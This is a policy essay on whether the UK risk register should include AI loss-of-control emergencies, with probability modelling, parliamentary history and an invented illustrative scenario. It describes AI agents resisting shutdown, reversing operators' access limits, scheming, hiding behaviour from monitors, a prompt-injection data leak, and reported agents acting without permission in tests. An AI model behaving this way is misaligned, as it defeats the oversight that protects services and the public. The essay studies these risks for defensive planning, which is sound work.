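The November 2026 cyber attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution to a real event. According to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026), the department detected the incident on a Thursday night and took a range of services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to access its systems. The prime minister's office had found no evidence that the attackers had targeted other departments.

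According to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*, Andy Burnham called the attack "enabled using AI tools" because of the "speed and nature of the activity" that officials had observed. This evidence is indirect. The government had not publicly identified the tools or methods, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against mistaking that assessment for a completed forensic finding.

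The known harm was far smaller than in the register's cyber scenarios. The Department for Work and Pensions reports in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that regular benefit and pension payments continued and that it had no evidence of customer data loss, although the investigation was still under way. By early December it had restored the online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people use, but warned that access might be intermittent.

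"Enabled" could mean that the attackers would have failed without AI, in which case AI accounts for the entire incident. It could also mean that they would have succeeded without it, but a few weeks later or with a larger team. The NCSC's description of other recent attacks is closer to the second possibility. IBTimes UK reports that the agency found that the weaknesses were not new and that AI tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of ordinary attackers. AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

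The NCSC was describing more efficient versions of familiar attacks, which supports the amplifier view of cyber risk. But its description does not give officials a number to use in a score. If AI doubled the rate of successful attacks, half of them would be due to AI, yet investigators might be unable to tell which half.

Officials could estimate the effect better by comparing the total number of successful attacks before and after AI tools spread. Counting only AI-assisted attacks could mislead them. ITPro found that the NCSC received many more reports of such attacks in November, but some attackers may have switched from older methods, and victims may have become better at recognising AI. Either change would increase reports of AI-assisted attacks even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

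### When many risks share a cause

The owner of each scenario judges AI's effect on that scenario alone, but small increases in risk across many scenarios can add up to a large change for the country as a whole.

Suppose ten scenarios each have a 3% chance of happening within the same period, and one happening does not change the chance of another. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If AI raises the likelihood of each to 6%, the chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. The government, which faces all ten, therefore sees an increase of about 20 percentage points, while the owner of each scenario sees an increase of three.

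In this example, the ten scenarios would move up a band because 6% is above the 5% boundary. If AI instead raised each of them from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one emergency would rise from 18% to 34%, but the published grid would not change because all ten would stay in the 1–5% band.

The assumption that these scenarios are independent is also doubtful. If criminals obtain a powerful new AI hacking tool, they can use it against hospitals, water companies and banks in the same month. The scenarios then have a common cause, so several are more likely to happen together.

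For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that such a tool becomes widely available. If it does, each of the ten scenarios has a 33% chance of happening. If it does not, each has a 3% chance. The average for each scenario is still 6%, because 0.1 × 33% + 0.9 × 3% = 6%. The owners would therefore report the same likelihood as before, but the chance of several emergencies would be very different:

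| Ten scenarios | At least one happens | Three or more happen | Five or more happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% each, independent | 26% | 0.3% | 0.0005% |
| 6% each, independent | 46% | 1.9% | 0.015% |
| 6% each on average, with a common cause | 33% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

A common cause makes at least one emergency less likely than if the emergencies were independent, because it concentrates them in the bad outcome. But it raises the chance of five or more from about 1 in 6,600 to about 1 in 50. A government that could cope with two emergencies but not five would be in much greater danger, even though every scenario had the same score.

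The register's new entries for cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems each give a likelihood of 5–25%. If the true figure for each is 15% and the attacks are independent, the chance of all three within two years is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. If they always happened together, it would be 15%. The true chance is probably somewhere between, but the three scores are the same in both cases. They also don't show whether the attacks would come in the same week or 18 months apart.

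Separate scoring can create inconsistencies too. One department might assume that AI will improve quickly over the next two years, and another that it will improve slowly. Their scores would then differ partly because of these assumptions rather than the risks themselves. The Cabinet Office could reduce this problem by giving every department the same assumptions about AI and asking each to also score its risks under faster progress.

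### Planning for common consequences

Defenders of the amplifier approach can reply that emergency planners do not need to predict the exact combination of events, because they already prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share. When an MP asked whether the country could cope with extreme weather, a cyber attack and supply disruption at once, Jarvis answered that officials look for linked and compounding risks during every update. He added that the government develops "flexible, generic capabilities" for the common consequences of several simultaneous events.

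Some UK emergency planning already considers how risks combine. The government advises infrastructure operators to consider whether their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened together. The Cabinet Office has announced a multi-day exercise for 2027, the largest of its kind in decades, to test how well the government would handle hybrid attacks, in which an enemy combines methods such as cyber attacks and sabotage.

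Planners can prepare for many combinations of risks without writing a separate plan for each. Ten scenarios can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody could write a useful plan for them all. A hospital with backup power, stored water and a way to work without computers is better prepared for most of these combinations, including some that officials have not imagined.

However, planners still need to know how many emergencies could happen at once, because that determines how much equipment to keep. Suppose each of ten water companies would need 50 extra tankers in a serious outage. If two outages rarely coincide, a shared fleet of 100 tankers is almost always enough and costs far less than giving each company its own. But if attackers use one AI tool to disable four companies in the same week, the companies need 200 tankers, twice as many as the fleet has, even though the plan for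 each outage may be sound. Insurers face a similar problem when they cover many houses on the same flood plain.

The UK government acknowledges that a water outage may overwhelm the usual response if it affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks or months. It says officials might then consider evacuating people to areas with water. Evacuation also becomes harder when outages share a common cause, because neighbouring areas may have lost their supply.

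The cause of an emergency can also affect the recovery. Engineers usually try to restore electricity after a storm as soon as they safely can, but after the November attack the Department for Work and Pensions restored its services in phases because bringing them back too quickly "could create a much bigger risk for customers". An attacker may still have access or return through the same weakness. Responders therefore need to know whether an attack caused the outage, even if the people who have lost a service need the same help either way.

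The register already allows for some of these differences by separating cyber attacks from accidental failures. An AI tool that speeds up a familiar attack fits this arrangement fairly well, but a system that resists its operators is harder to place. If such a system disrupted a water company, officials could follow the water outage plan to supply bottled water, but the plan for a human attacker would not cover who could shut the system down or how to check that no copies were still running.

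## The case for giving AI emergencies their own scenario

The main argument for a separate AI scenario is that responding to an AI emergency would involve tasks that nobody is assigned under plans for floods, pandemics and blackouts. If an AI system began to damage services and its operators could not stop it, officials would first have to recognise that failures in different places had the same cause. They would then need to reach the developer at any hour, find out where copies of the system were running, and persuade companies or governments abroad to shut down the computers involved.

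An AI emergency might affect the public much as an ordinary computer failure would. Under the register's rule for adding scenarios, the case for a new entry therefore depends mostly on whether AI emergencies require different planning.

Writing a scenario also gives officials something to rehearse. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) report in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that the exercises confirmed their suspicion that policymakers know little about what such an incident could involve.

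### Calls for change since 2023

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that studies extreme risks, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of its emergency scenarios. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* said that AI risks were "missing from the acute risks", although the government accepted that AI had acute effects. Its examples were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation that AI could make worse. These examples fit the amplifier approach at least as well as they fit a separate AI scenario, because officials could add AI's effect to existing entries.

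Two of CLTR's more general comments better support the case for a separate scenario. It wanted officials to assess how quickly each acute risk develops and whether the response plans would work. It also wanted pandemic planners to look beyond past outbreaks and consider what is "feasible and possible". If officials did the same for AI, the lack of a past catastrophe would not prevent them from writing a scenario.

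In August 2023, CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing paper for policymakers. It called the UK "inadequately resilient" to AI risks (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023). Most of its nine summary recommendations were about prevention, and none was for a register entry. Two would still help someone writing a scenario. One was to collect and analyse AI incidents systematically, which would supply some of the missing evidence. The other was to set "red lines" that keep autonomous agents out of functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. If operators respected those lines, planners could exclude some of the worst scenarios.

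CLTR also reported on 25 September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relies heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, according to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. A plan in which ministers order a company to switch off its system would therefore depend on a legal power that, according to CLTR, they do not have.

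Members of both Houses of Parliament raised the subject in 2026. In a debate on 8 January, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable (Hansard, 2026). He had prepared his speech with help from ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful systems, and he cited a warning from the head of MI5 that autonomous AI might evade human oversight. In a similar exchange later that month, a peer quoted the AI Security Institute on a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister for an update (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

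Most of these people wanted stronger control of AI in general, but in February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked directly whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios.

### The government's reply and the AI risk register

Jarvis answered on 25 February that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department's separate AI risk register "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios". The remaining dispute is whether these scenarios belong among the national emergencies, where they would be open to outside challenge and linked to emergency plans.

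Ministers have revealed little about the AI risk register. Feryal Clark, a science minister, told Parliament in September 2024 that a team called the Central AI Risk Function had kept it since 2023. According to an earlier parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the register lists individual AI risks and outlines the likelihood and impact of each.

That earlier answer weakens the argument for leaving AI unscored in the CRA, because another government team was already assessing the likelihood and impact of AI risks. Ministers have not said whether those assessments use numbers or words.

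In February 2024 the department promised to begin a call for evidence on the register that spring. When an MP asked how many risks the register contained, the minister repeated a commitment to publish it but gave no number, according to a second answer on Parallel Parliament. In December 2024, Lord Vallance was still answering a question about whether the new government would introduce the register. None of these answers describes what a loss-of-control scenario contains. Outside experts can dispute the 2.5% fatality ratio in the pandemic scenario, but they have no comparable figure to dispute for AI.

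The two registers also differ in what the government does about a listed risk. For catastrophic risks in the NSRA, the Cabinet Office has an internal plan with thresholds for taking charge. Saqib Bhatti, then a science minister, said in 2024 that the Central AI Risk Function finds an owner for each risk in the AI register. When an MP asked whether the department had a deadline for acting once it listed a risk, Bhatti replied that the right plan depended on the nature of the risk. That may be sensible for biased hiring software, but it leaves unclear who would take charge in an emergency.

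An MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control of AI across government. In his answer on 5 March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals, but named no coordinating body or response plan. Later that month another MP asked how the institute received systematic information about incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan replied that it worked closely with AI developers, but did not mention any way for a hospital or water company to report that an AI system was misbehaving.

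Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that the prime minister broke up the science department in July and divided its work among other departments and his own office. All of the answers about the AI risk register predate that change, so they don't establish who is responsible for the register now. The classified NSRA could also contain an AI emergency that the public register omits, but Jarvis did not suggest this when he had the chance.

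### The promises of October and November 2026

On 12 October, the government came much closer to accepting the case for separate planning. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that a major incident involving AI agents could move "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise and capabilities. This is close to saying that AI meets the register's test for a separate scenario.

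The practical promises were more cautious and did not include a new entry in the register. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials would look at ways to identify and report near misses, and would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals from AI risks, including loss of control.

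In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says the announcement includes "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warns that any duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services. This would be a serious weakness in an emergency, because a hospital would know that its records were unavailable, but the developer would be more likely to know what its system was doing and whether the same thing was happening elsewhere.

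On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. The next day Burnham called for an international agreement on four principles. The first is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

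An emergency scenario would test that ability, but Burnham's statement does not mention the risk register. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and described £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. He also promised to pass the cyber bill, which requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and scheduled a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The committee could decide who takes charge when an AI system goes wrong. The 24-hour limit is less reassuring if AI incidents move faster than others, as the Cabinet Office expects.

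### How much control people lose

Before officials can write a scenario, they have to decide what "loss of control" includes. When an MP asked how the science department defined the term, Narayan began his reply with the same general remarks about unforeseen behaviour that he used in his answer on coordination. The Cabinet Office has since described it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. That description could cover anything from an agent ignoring an instruction for ten minutes to a permanent catastrophe.

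Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, uses the term to mean that people have no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. This difference matters especially for emergency planning because, under the report's stricter definition, a government could plan to prevent or survive the event but not to end it.

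Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard it is to interrupt:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

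They derived these categories from 12 scenarios in published research, which they plotted by severity and persistence on scales from 0 to 100. The scales are arbitrary, and they used economic damage as a proxy for both, so the chart is better for comparing scenarios than for measuring them. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. They warn that none of their boundaries is exact, and they do not estimate likelihoods.

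Bounded loss of control is the natural subject for an emergency scenario, because deviation is usually too mild for a national register and an emergency service can't prepare to recover from extinction. The strict case may be better suited to a different kind of plan that concentrates on prevention, but being unable to plan for recovery doesn't make that case impossible.

Stix and colleagues also distinguish a system with harmful goals from one that malfunctions. They think occasional malfunctions could continue even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. Officials could therefore write a scenario without settling whether an AI system will ever "want" to escape. They would only need to assume that it has enough access to cause harm and that its operators cannot stop it quickly.

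### Warning signs

Emergency planners also need to know when to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that might precede a threat and then look for real examples. They suggest watching for seven kinds of behaviour in AI systems:

- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
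- deception
- resistance to shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring money, access or computing power without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation
- gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

They then define warning levels that depend on where people have observed these signs and how much harm followed:

| Level | What people have observed |
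| --- | --- |
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, evidence of deliberate concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

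A government could attach an action to each level. At level 3, for example, the Cabinet Office might check its contacts with developers, and at level 4 it might take charge of the response. The levels would then work like the thresholds in its plans for catastrophic risks.

The scale has weaknesses as a trigger. It separates tests from ordinary use, but in 2026 agents under test broke into real organisations' systems, which fits neither category well. A system good at hiding its behaviour would produce few warning signs, so a low level could mean either that AI is safe or that people have missed the danger. A trigger based on widespread incidents might also come too late for an event that spreads within hours.

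Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions. This seems to support the government's classification of the risk as chronic, but a gradual cause can still lead to a sudden emergency, as when climate change leads to floods. A register entry would be little help if people handed over decisions so slowly that no emergency began.

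### An illustrative scenario

The following scenario illustrates a bounded loss of control. It is not a forecast or an official assessment, and all of its numbers are invented. The last column shows which parts have some evidence and which are guesses.

| Field | Illustration | Evidence or guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating event | A foreign company's AI agents maintain software for many organisations. After a faulty update they exceed their instructions and reverse staff's attempts to limit their access. Nobody intended any harm. | Evidence that agents can take unsanctioned actions; sustained resistance in ordinary use is a guess |
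| Spread | Within 36 hours the agents disrupt 40 UK organisations. Copies are running in four countries. | Evidence that one supplier's fault can affect many organisations; the copying and the numbers are guesses |
| Duration | Serious disruption lasts ten days. Checks and rebuilding take three months. | Guess |
| Services affected | Hospitals lose access to records, some card payments fail, and deliveries of food and medicine are late. | Evidence for what happens when each service fails; the combination is a guess |
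| Response assumptions | The developer stops the copies on its own servers within a day. Computing companies abroad take ten days to stop the rest, and the UK cannot compel them. | Evidence from CLTR that UK powers are inadequate; the timings are guesses |
| Capabilities required | Officials can link separate reports to one cause, reach the developer at any hour, request shutdowns abroad, keep services running without AI, and confirm that no copies remain. | Follows from the other fields; how well the UK could do these things is a guess |

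The evidence is strongest for the initiating event. The AI Security Institute reports that agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations without permission, and that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That is encouraging, but probably close to the best case, because the institute was running the test itself and knew which agents to stop. The hour also excludes any time the agents misbehaved before staff noticed. A hospital might spend days treating the same behaviour as an ordinary software fault.

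Although the duration is a guess, its effect on the score is easy to calculate. Suppose the disruption costs £150 million a day and rebuilding costs £500 million. A ten-day disruption would then cost £2 billion (10 × £150 million + £500 million), which is "significant" on the register's economic scale. If officials could stop every copy in three days, the cost would fall to £950 million, which is "moderate". The disruption would have to last about nine weeks to reach the £10 billion needed for a catastrophic economic score.

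This calculation gives planners a reason to care about arrangements with other countries, even though the figures are invented. In the illustration, the developer acts within a day, so acting faster would make little difference. The delay comes from the computing companies abroad. An expert who thinks those companies would act within hours can change that assumption and recalculate the cost.

The illustration includes no likelihood estimate because none of this evidence provides one. The House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control as uncertain. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a national priority, but their figure is hypothetical and covers no stated period. Officials could still use the illustration in an exercise without an estimate. To place it on the register's grid, they would need to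 estimate how likely a specific event is within a set number of years.

### Is it a cyber attack under another name?

Critics of a separate entry can object that the illustration describes a cyber attack. The agents enter computer systems and disrupt services, and the same engineers would repair the damage. The UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, already deals with such behaviour. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that on 4 August the NCSC warned about AI models that had taken unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive actions on the internet. The government also intends to address loss of control partly through a cyber security bill. A new entry could duplicate this work and leave two teams arguing over who was in charge.

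One way to test the objection is to replace the AI agents in the illustration with a criminal gang and see which fields change. The services affected stay the same, and the spread could be similar, since a gang can attack a shared supplier. If only effects count, the objection is right and the illustration does not deserve its own entry.

The response changes much more, because the developer of a malfunctioning AI system, unlike a gang, will probably help the victims. The developer may have records of what the agents did and a way to stop some of them, so finding it becomes one of the first tasks. The police can try to arrest a gang or seize its money, but neither would stop a copy of an AI system on a server abroad.

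Cutting off access is also harder. A hospital can usually block a criminal without losing anything it needs, but in the illustration it gave the agents access because they maintain its software. Blocking them could stop both the damage and essential maintenance, so managers would need to know in advance which services could run without the agents.

The cause also affects whether anyone reports the problem. The Prime Minister's Office says organisations will have to report a "serious attack" within 24 hours, but a manager might not recognise a contractor's faulty AI system as one. If each of the 40 organisations treats its failure as a private dispute with a supplier, officials may not see the pattern. Written evidence on the bill, published by UK Parliament, lists better intelligence about incidents involving autonomous systems among its most urgent requests.

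Officials would also struggle to score the illustration as an attack, because nobody in it intends harm. It fits better with accidents, but those are assessed over five years, and AI may change too much in that time for a reliable estimate.

The register's new entries for digital failures would be a reasonable place for an AI system that malfunctions after a faulty update and stays broken until engineers repair it. They are less suitable for AI agents that reverse the repairs, because the usual recovery plan assumes that a repaired system stays repaired.

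A simpler option would be to add an AI variant to one of these entries, with instructions for contacting developers and requesting shutdowns abroad. This might be enough if the NCSC and the AI Security Institute agree on who leads. Officials could test it in the large national exercise planned for 2027 by giving participants a digital failure with a hidden AI cause. If the existing cyber plan works with only a contact list added, a variant will be enough. If participants cannot establish who has the authority to stop the system, or keep restoring services that the agents then disable again, the case for a separate scenario will be much stronger.

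## The case for modelling causes and probabilities instead of choosing one scenario

Officials need a likelihood to place an AI scenario on the register's grid, and no past catastrophe provides one. Some risk analysts try to solve this by estimating the likelihood of each step towards the catastrophe separately. Nobody knows how often AI agents would escape their operators for ten days, but engineers can test how often a monitoring tool misses forbidden behaviour, and officials can ask how quickly a foreign computing company would shut down a customer's servers. The analysts map the ways harm could arise and attach a probability to each step before choosing a planning scenario from the outcomes on the map.

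Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor's core. Such accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their likelihood reliably by counting past cases.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts with the event analysts want to avoid, which they call the top event, and works backwards to its causes. If several things must all go wrong, analysts multiply their probabilities. Sometimes any one of several failures is enough. For example, a monitoring tool might miss forbidden behaviour because the AI hides it (say, 20% of the time) or because nobody reads the alerts (12.5%). If these failures are independent, neither happens 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), so the tool fails 30% of the time.

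An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts from an event and branches wherever the outcome could differ, for example on whether hospitals can work without the AI. Analysts multiply the probabilities along a branch to find how likely its outcome is.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two. The top event is the knot in the middle, with its causes spreading out to the left and its consequences to the right. Analysts also mark the safeguards on each path. Safeguards on the left make the top event less likely, and those on the right limit the damage. The probability of a path to the top event is:

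P(path) = P(initiating event) × P(safeguard 1 fails) × P(safeguard 2 fails) × …

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier failures, so the term for safeguard 2 is the chance that it fails given that safeguard 1 has failed. Ignoring this can change the answer by a factor of more than ten.

### When safeguards fail together

The numbers in this example are invented. AI agents maintain software for many organisations, and there is a 20% chance that they seriously exceed their instructions within five years. Three safeguards could stop them: the developer's monitoring, the operators' ability to cut off the agents' access, and an emergency shutdown by the companies whose computers run the agents. Each safeguard fails 30% of the time.

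| How the safeguards fail | Calculation | Chance over five years | Likelihood band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 20% × 30% × 30% × 30% | 0.54% | 0.2–1% |
| Partly together | 20% × 30% × 60% × 80% | 2.9% | 1–5% |
| The other two always fail when monitoring does | 20% × 30% × 100% × 100% | 6% | 5–25% |

The scenario is two likelihood bands higher in the bottom row than in the top row, although no individual safeguard is less reliable. A team that tested each safeguard separately could find a 30% failure rate in all three cases.

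Safeguards against AI could easily fail together because some depend on others. Operators cut off access after monitoring alerts them, and computing companies shut down servers when asked. If AI agents hide their behaviour from the monitoring, neither step happens. Unlike a flood, a capable AI system might also look for ways around several safeguards at once.

Dependence between safeguards also affects where the government should spend money. If the safeguards are independent, halving the failure rate of any one of them halves the risk, from 0.54% to 0.27%. If they all depend on monitoring, a faster shutdown procedure achieves nothing when monitoring fails, because nobody knows a shutdown is needed. A strict limit on which systems the agents can reach would be more useful, because it works even if nobody notices the problem. If that limit also failed 30% of the time, but independently of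 monitoring, it would reduce the risk from 6% to 1.8%.

An event tree then shows what might follow the disruption. Suppose the disruption has a 50% chance of lasting more than three days, and if it does, hospitals' backup arrangements have a 40% chance of failing too. This severe outcome would follow 20% of disruptions, so its chance over five years is about 0.1% if the safeguards are independent and 1.2% if they fail together. Whether officials consider it plausible enough to plan for could depend entirely on which of these they assume about the safeguards.

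### Adapting a method from nuclear power

An AI system is harder to model than a power grid. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can divide a grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. Modern AI systems can't be divided this way, and they may fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, therefore have assessors work both forwards from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and backwards from harms to people, society and the environment. In one of their examples, an attacker plants a misleading document where an AI assistant will store it. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions hidden in it, and sends private data to someone who should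 not have it. Breaking the path into steps lets an assessor ask where a safeguard could interrupt it.

To estimate the likelihood of misuse, an assessor might multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm follows. Assessors choose a likelihood band, so they do not have to give an exact percentage. The bands differ by orders of magnitude, from between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose from six levels of severity and record their evidence, their assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

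When several people assess the same system, they estimate the risk independently, then compare their reasoning wherever their estimates differ widely. The final result uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. The summary similarly shows the highest risk level among related scenarios. This keeps the worst danger visible but, like the UK's separate scores, does not capture how small risks add up.

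In 2025 the tool was an early test version in a spreadsheet. Specialists in high-risk industries had reviewed the method and liked how it breaks up complex scenarios, but their approval is not evidence that its estimates are accurate.

### A bow-tie for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 applies a full bow-tie analysis to loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The researchers identified six threats and six consequences. One threat is an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, which they gave a 20% chance before any safeguards. They estimated that training the system to accept correction would fail 60% of the time, monitoring 50%, and techniques for giving very capable systems the right goals 45%. By their estimates, the chance that this threat gets past all three safeguards is therefore 20% × 60% × 50% × 45%, or 2.7%.

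The researchers added the six paths together and ran 1,000 simulations in which every input varied within a range. The median chance of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. If the risk were the same every year until 2070, this would be about 1.5% over five years, which is within the register's 1–5% band. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, because AI's capabilities are changing quickly.

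The inputs come from expert surveys, books, papers and less formal sources, and the researchers often acknowledge in their notes that no source gives the number they used. For example, they inferred the 60% failure rate for containing an AI partly from online accounts of people who played an AI and persuaded a human guard to release them. Other inputs draw on estimates of the overall danger, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. The researchers point out that their result agrees with expert opinion, but some of that agreement comes from using expert estimates as inputs.

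The range is also misleadingly narrow. Each simulation drew every input independently, so high values for some usually cancelled out low values for others. If the experts were too optimistic about everything, their errors would not cancel. Setting every input on the left of the bow-tie to the low end of its range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the high end gives about 30%.

Even that wider range assumes that the barriers on each path fail independently. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that related failures could increase the risk. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the probabilities of the six paths would add up to about 38%. Some barriers also appear on several paths. For example, better techniques for giving AI the right goals would protect against three of the six threats, so all three paths would become more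 dangerous if those techniques did not work.

The severity result has a more basic problem: it is meant to show the expected severity if control is lost, but the formula also multiplies by the 12.8% chance of losing control. This gives 1.85 out of 10, from which the researchers conclude that safeguards would usually keep the damage low to moderate. Without that factor, their inputs give about 14, which exceeds the scale because they add up the scores for all six consequences. The same inputs imply a 23% chance that losing control leads to human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. A planner who relied on the 1.85 would badly underestimate the scenario's severity.

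Readers can find these problems because the table lists the inputs in detail. With only the 12.8% figure, they could accept or reject it but not see that it depends heavily on independent safeguards.

### Looking for unsafe control

Some safety engineers study how people lose control of a system without estimating how likely it is. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply an established theory of accidents called STAMP. In this theory, accidents happen when the people or machines in charge of a system fail to keep it within safe limits. The accompanying method, STPA, has four steps:

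- Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
- They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back.
- They look for control actions that could be unsafe.
- They work out why each unsafe action might occur.

A control action, such as shutting down AI agents with a kill switch, can be unsafe in four ways. An operator might not use the switch when it is needed, or might use it when nothing is wrong and cut off a service that people need. The operator might also use it too late, or turn the agents back on before engineers have fixed the problem.

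Barrett and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose goals differ from those its operator assumes. It obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its goals. The operator sees an obedient system and lets it continue, so the operator's misunderstanding is partly the cause of the failure.

STPA can also reveal accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, a monitoring system might correctly report every hour and an operator might respond within the required ten minutes, but an AI agent could do serious damage in five minutes. Every part would meet its specification, yet nobody could stop the damage in time. Analysts could miss this if their fault tree listed only broken components.

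Barrett and colleagues analysed a simple arrangement in which people directly control a process that contains AI. They left out deliberate sabotage by people and interactions between several AI agents, and it remains an open question whether the method works for AI as capable as humans. They also accept that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. STPA does not produce a probability, so officials could not use it alone to place AI on the register's grid, but they could use it to find paths for a fault tree before anyone assigns probabilities.

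### What the EU expects of developers

In the European Union, some of this work falls to the companies that build the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to identify each model's systemic risks, meaning risks that could cause large-scale harm, and to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk. The right number of scenarios and amount of detail depend on the risk. The wording does not require a worst case or a minimum likelihood.

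Scenarios are only the start of the analysis. Companies also gather outside information such as incident records and forecasts, test the AI, model how the risk could lead to harm, estimate the risk, and continue to monitor it after release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, notes that the modelling must use at least state-of-the-art methods and draw on the scenarios. Anthropic says it currently maps possible attackers, methods and harms to judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. This helps to decide whether the model needs more protection, but how likely the harm is remains a separate question.

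According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the Code lets companies express their estimates as a probability distribution, a range of percentages with a financial loss, or just a word such as "moderate". A company could therefore comply without producing a number that a government could put on a national risk grid.

The Code is more demanding about dates. Companies that define levels of risk must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates would help emergency planners judge when a scenario might need updating.

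A government would need more than the companies' scenarios to build its own. Companies assess risks from their own models, but a government also has to consider several companies' systems failing together. The EU's AI Office receives the companies' full safety frameworks, but confidentiality rules cover them, so emergency planners elsewhere may never see them.

### Invented inputs, missing paths and false precision

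The Oxford review by Ziosi and colleagues describes the main difficulties with modelling AI risk. Wisakanto contributed to it, so modellers recognise these problems in their own work.

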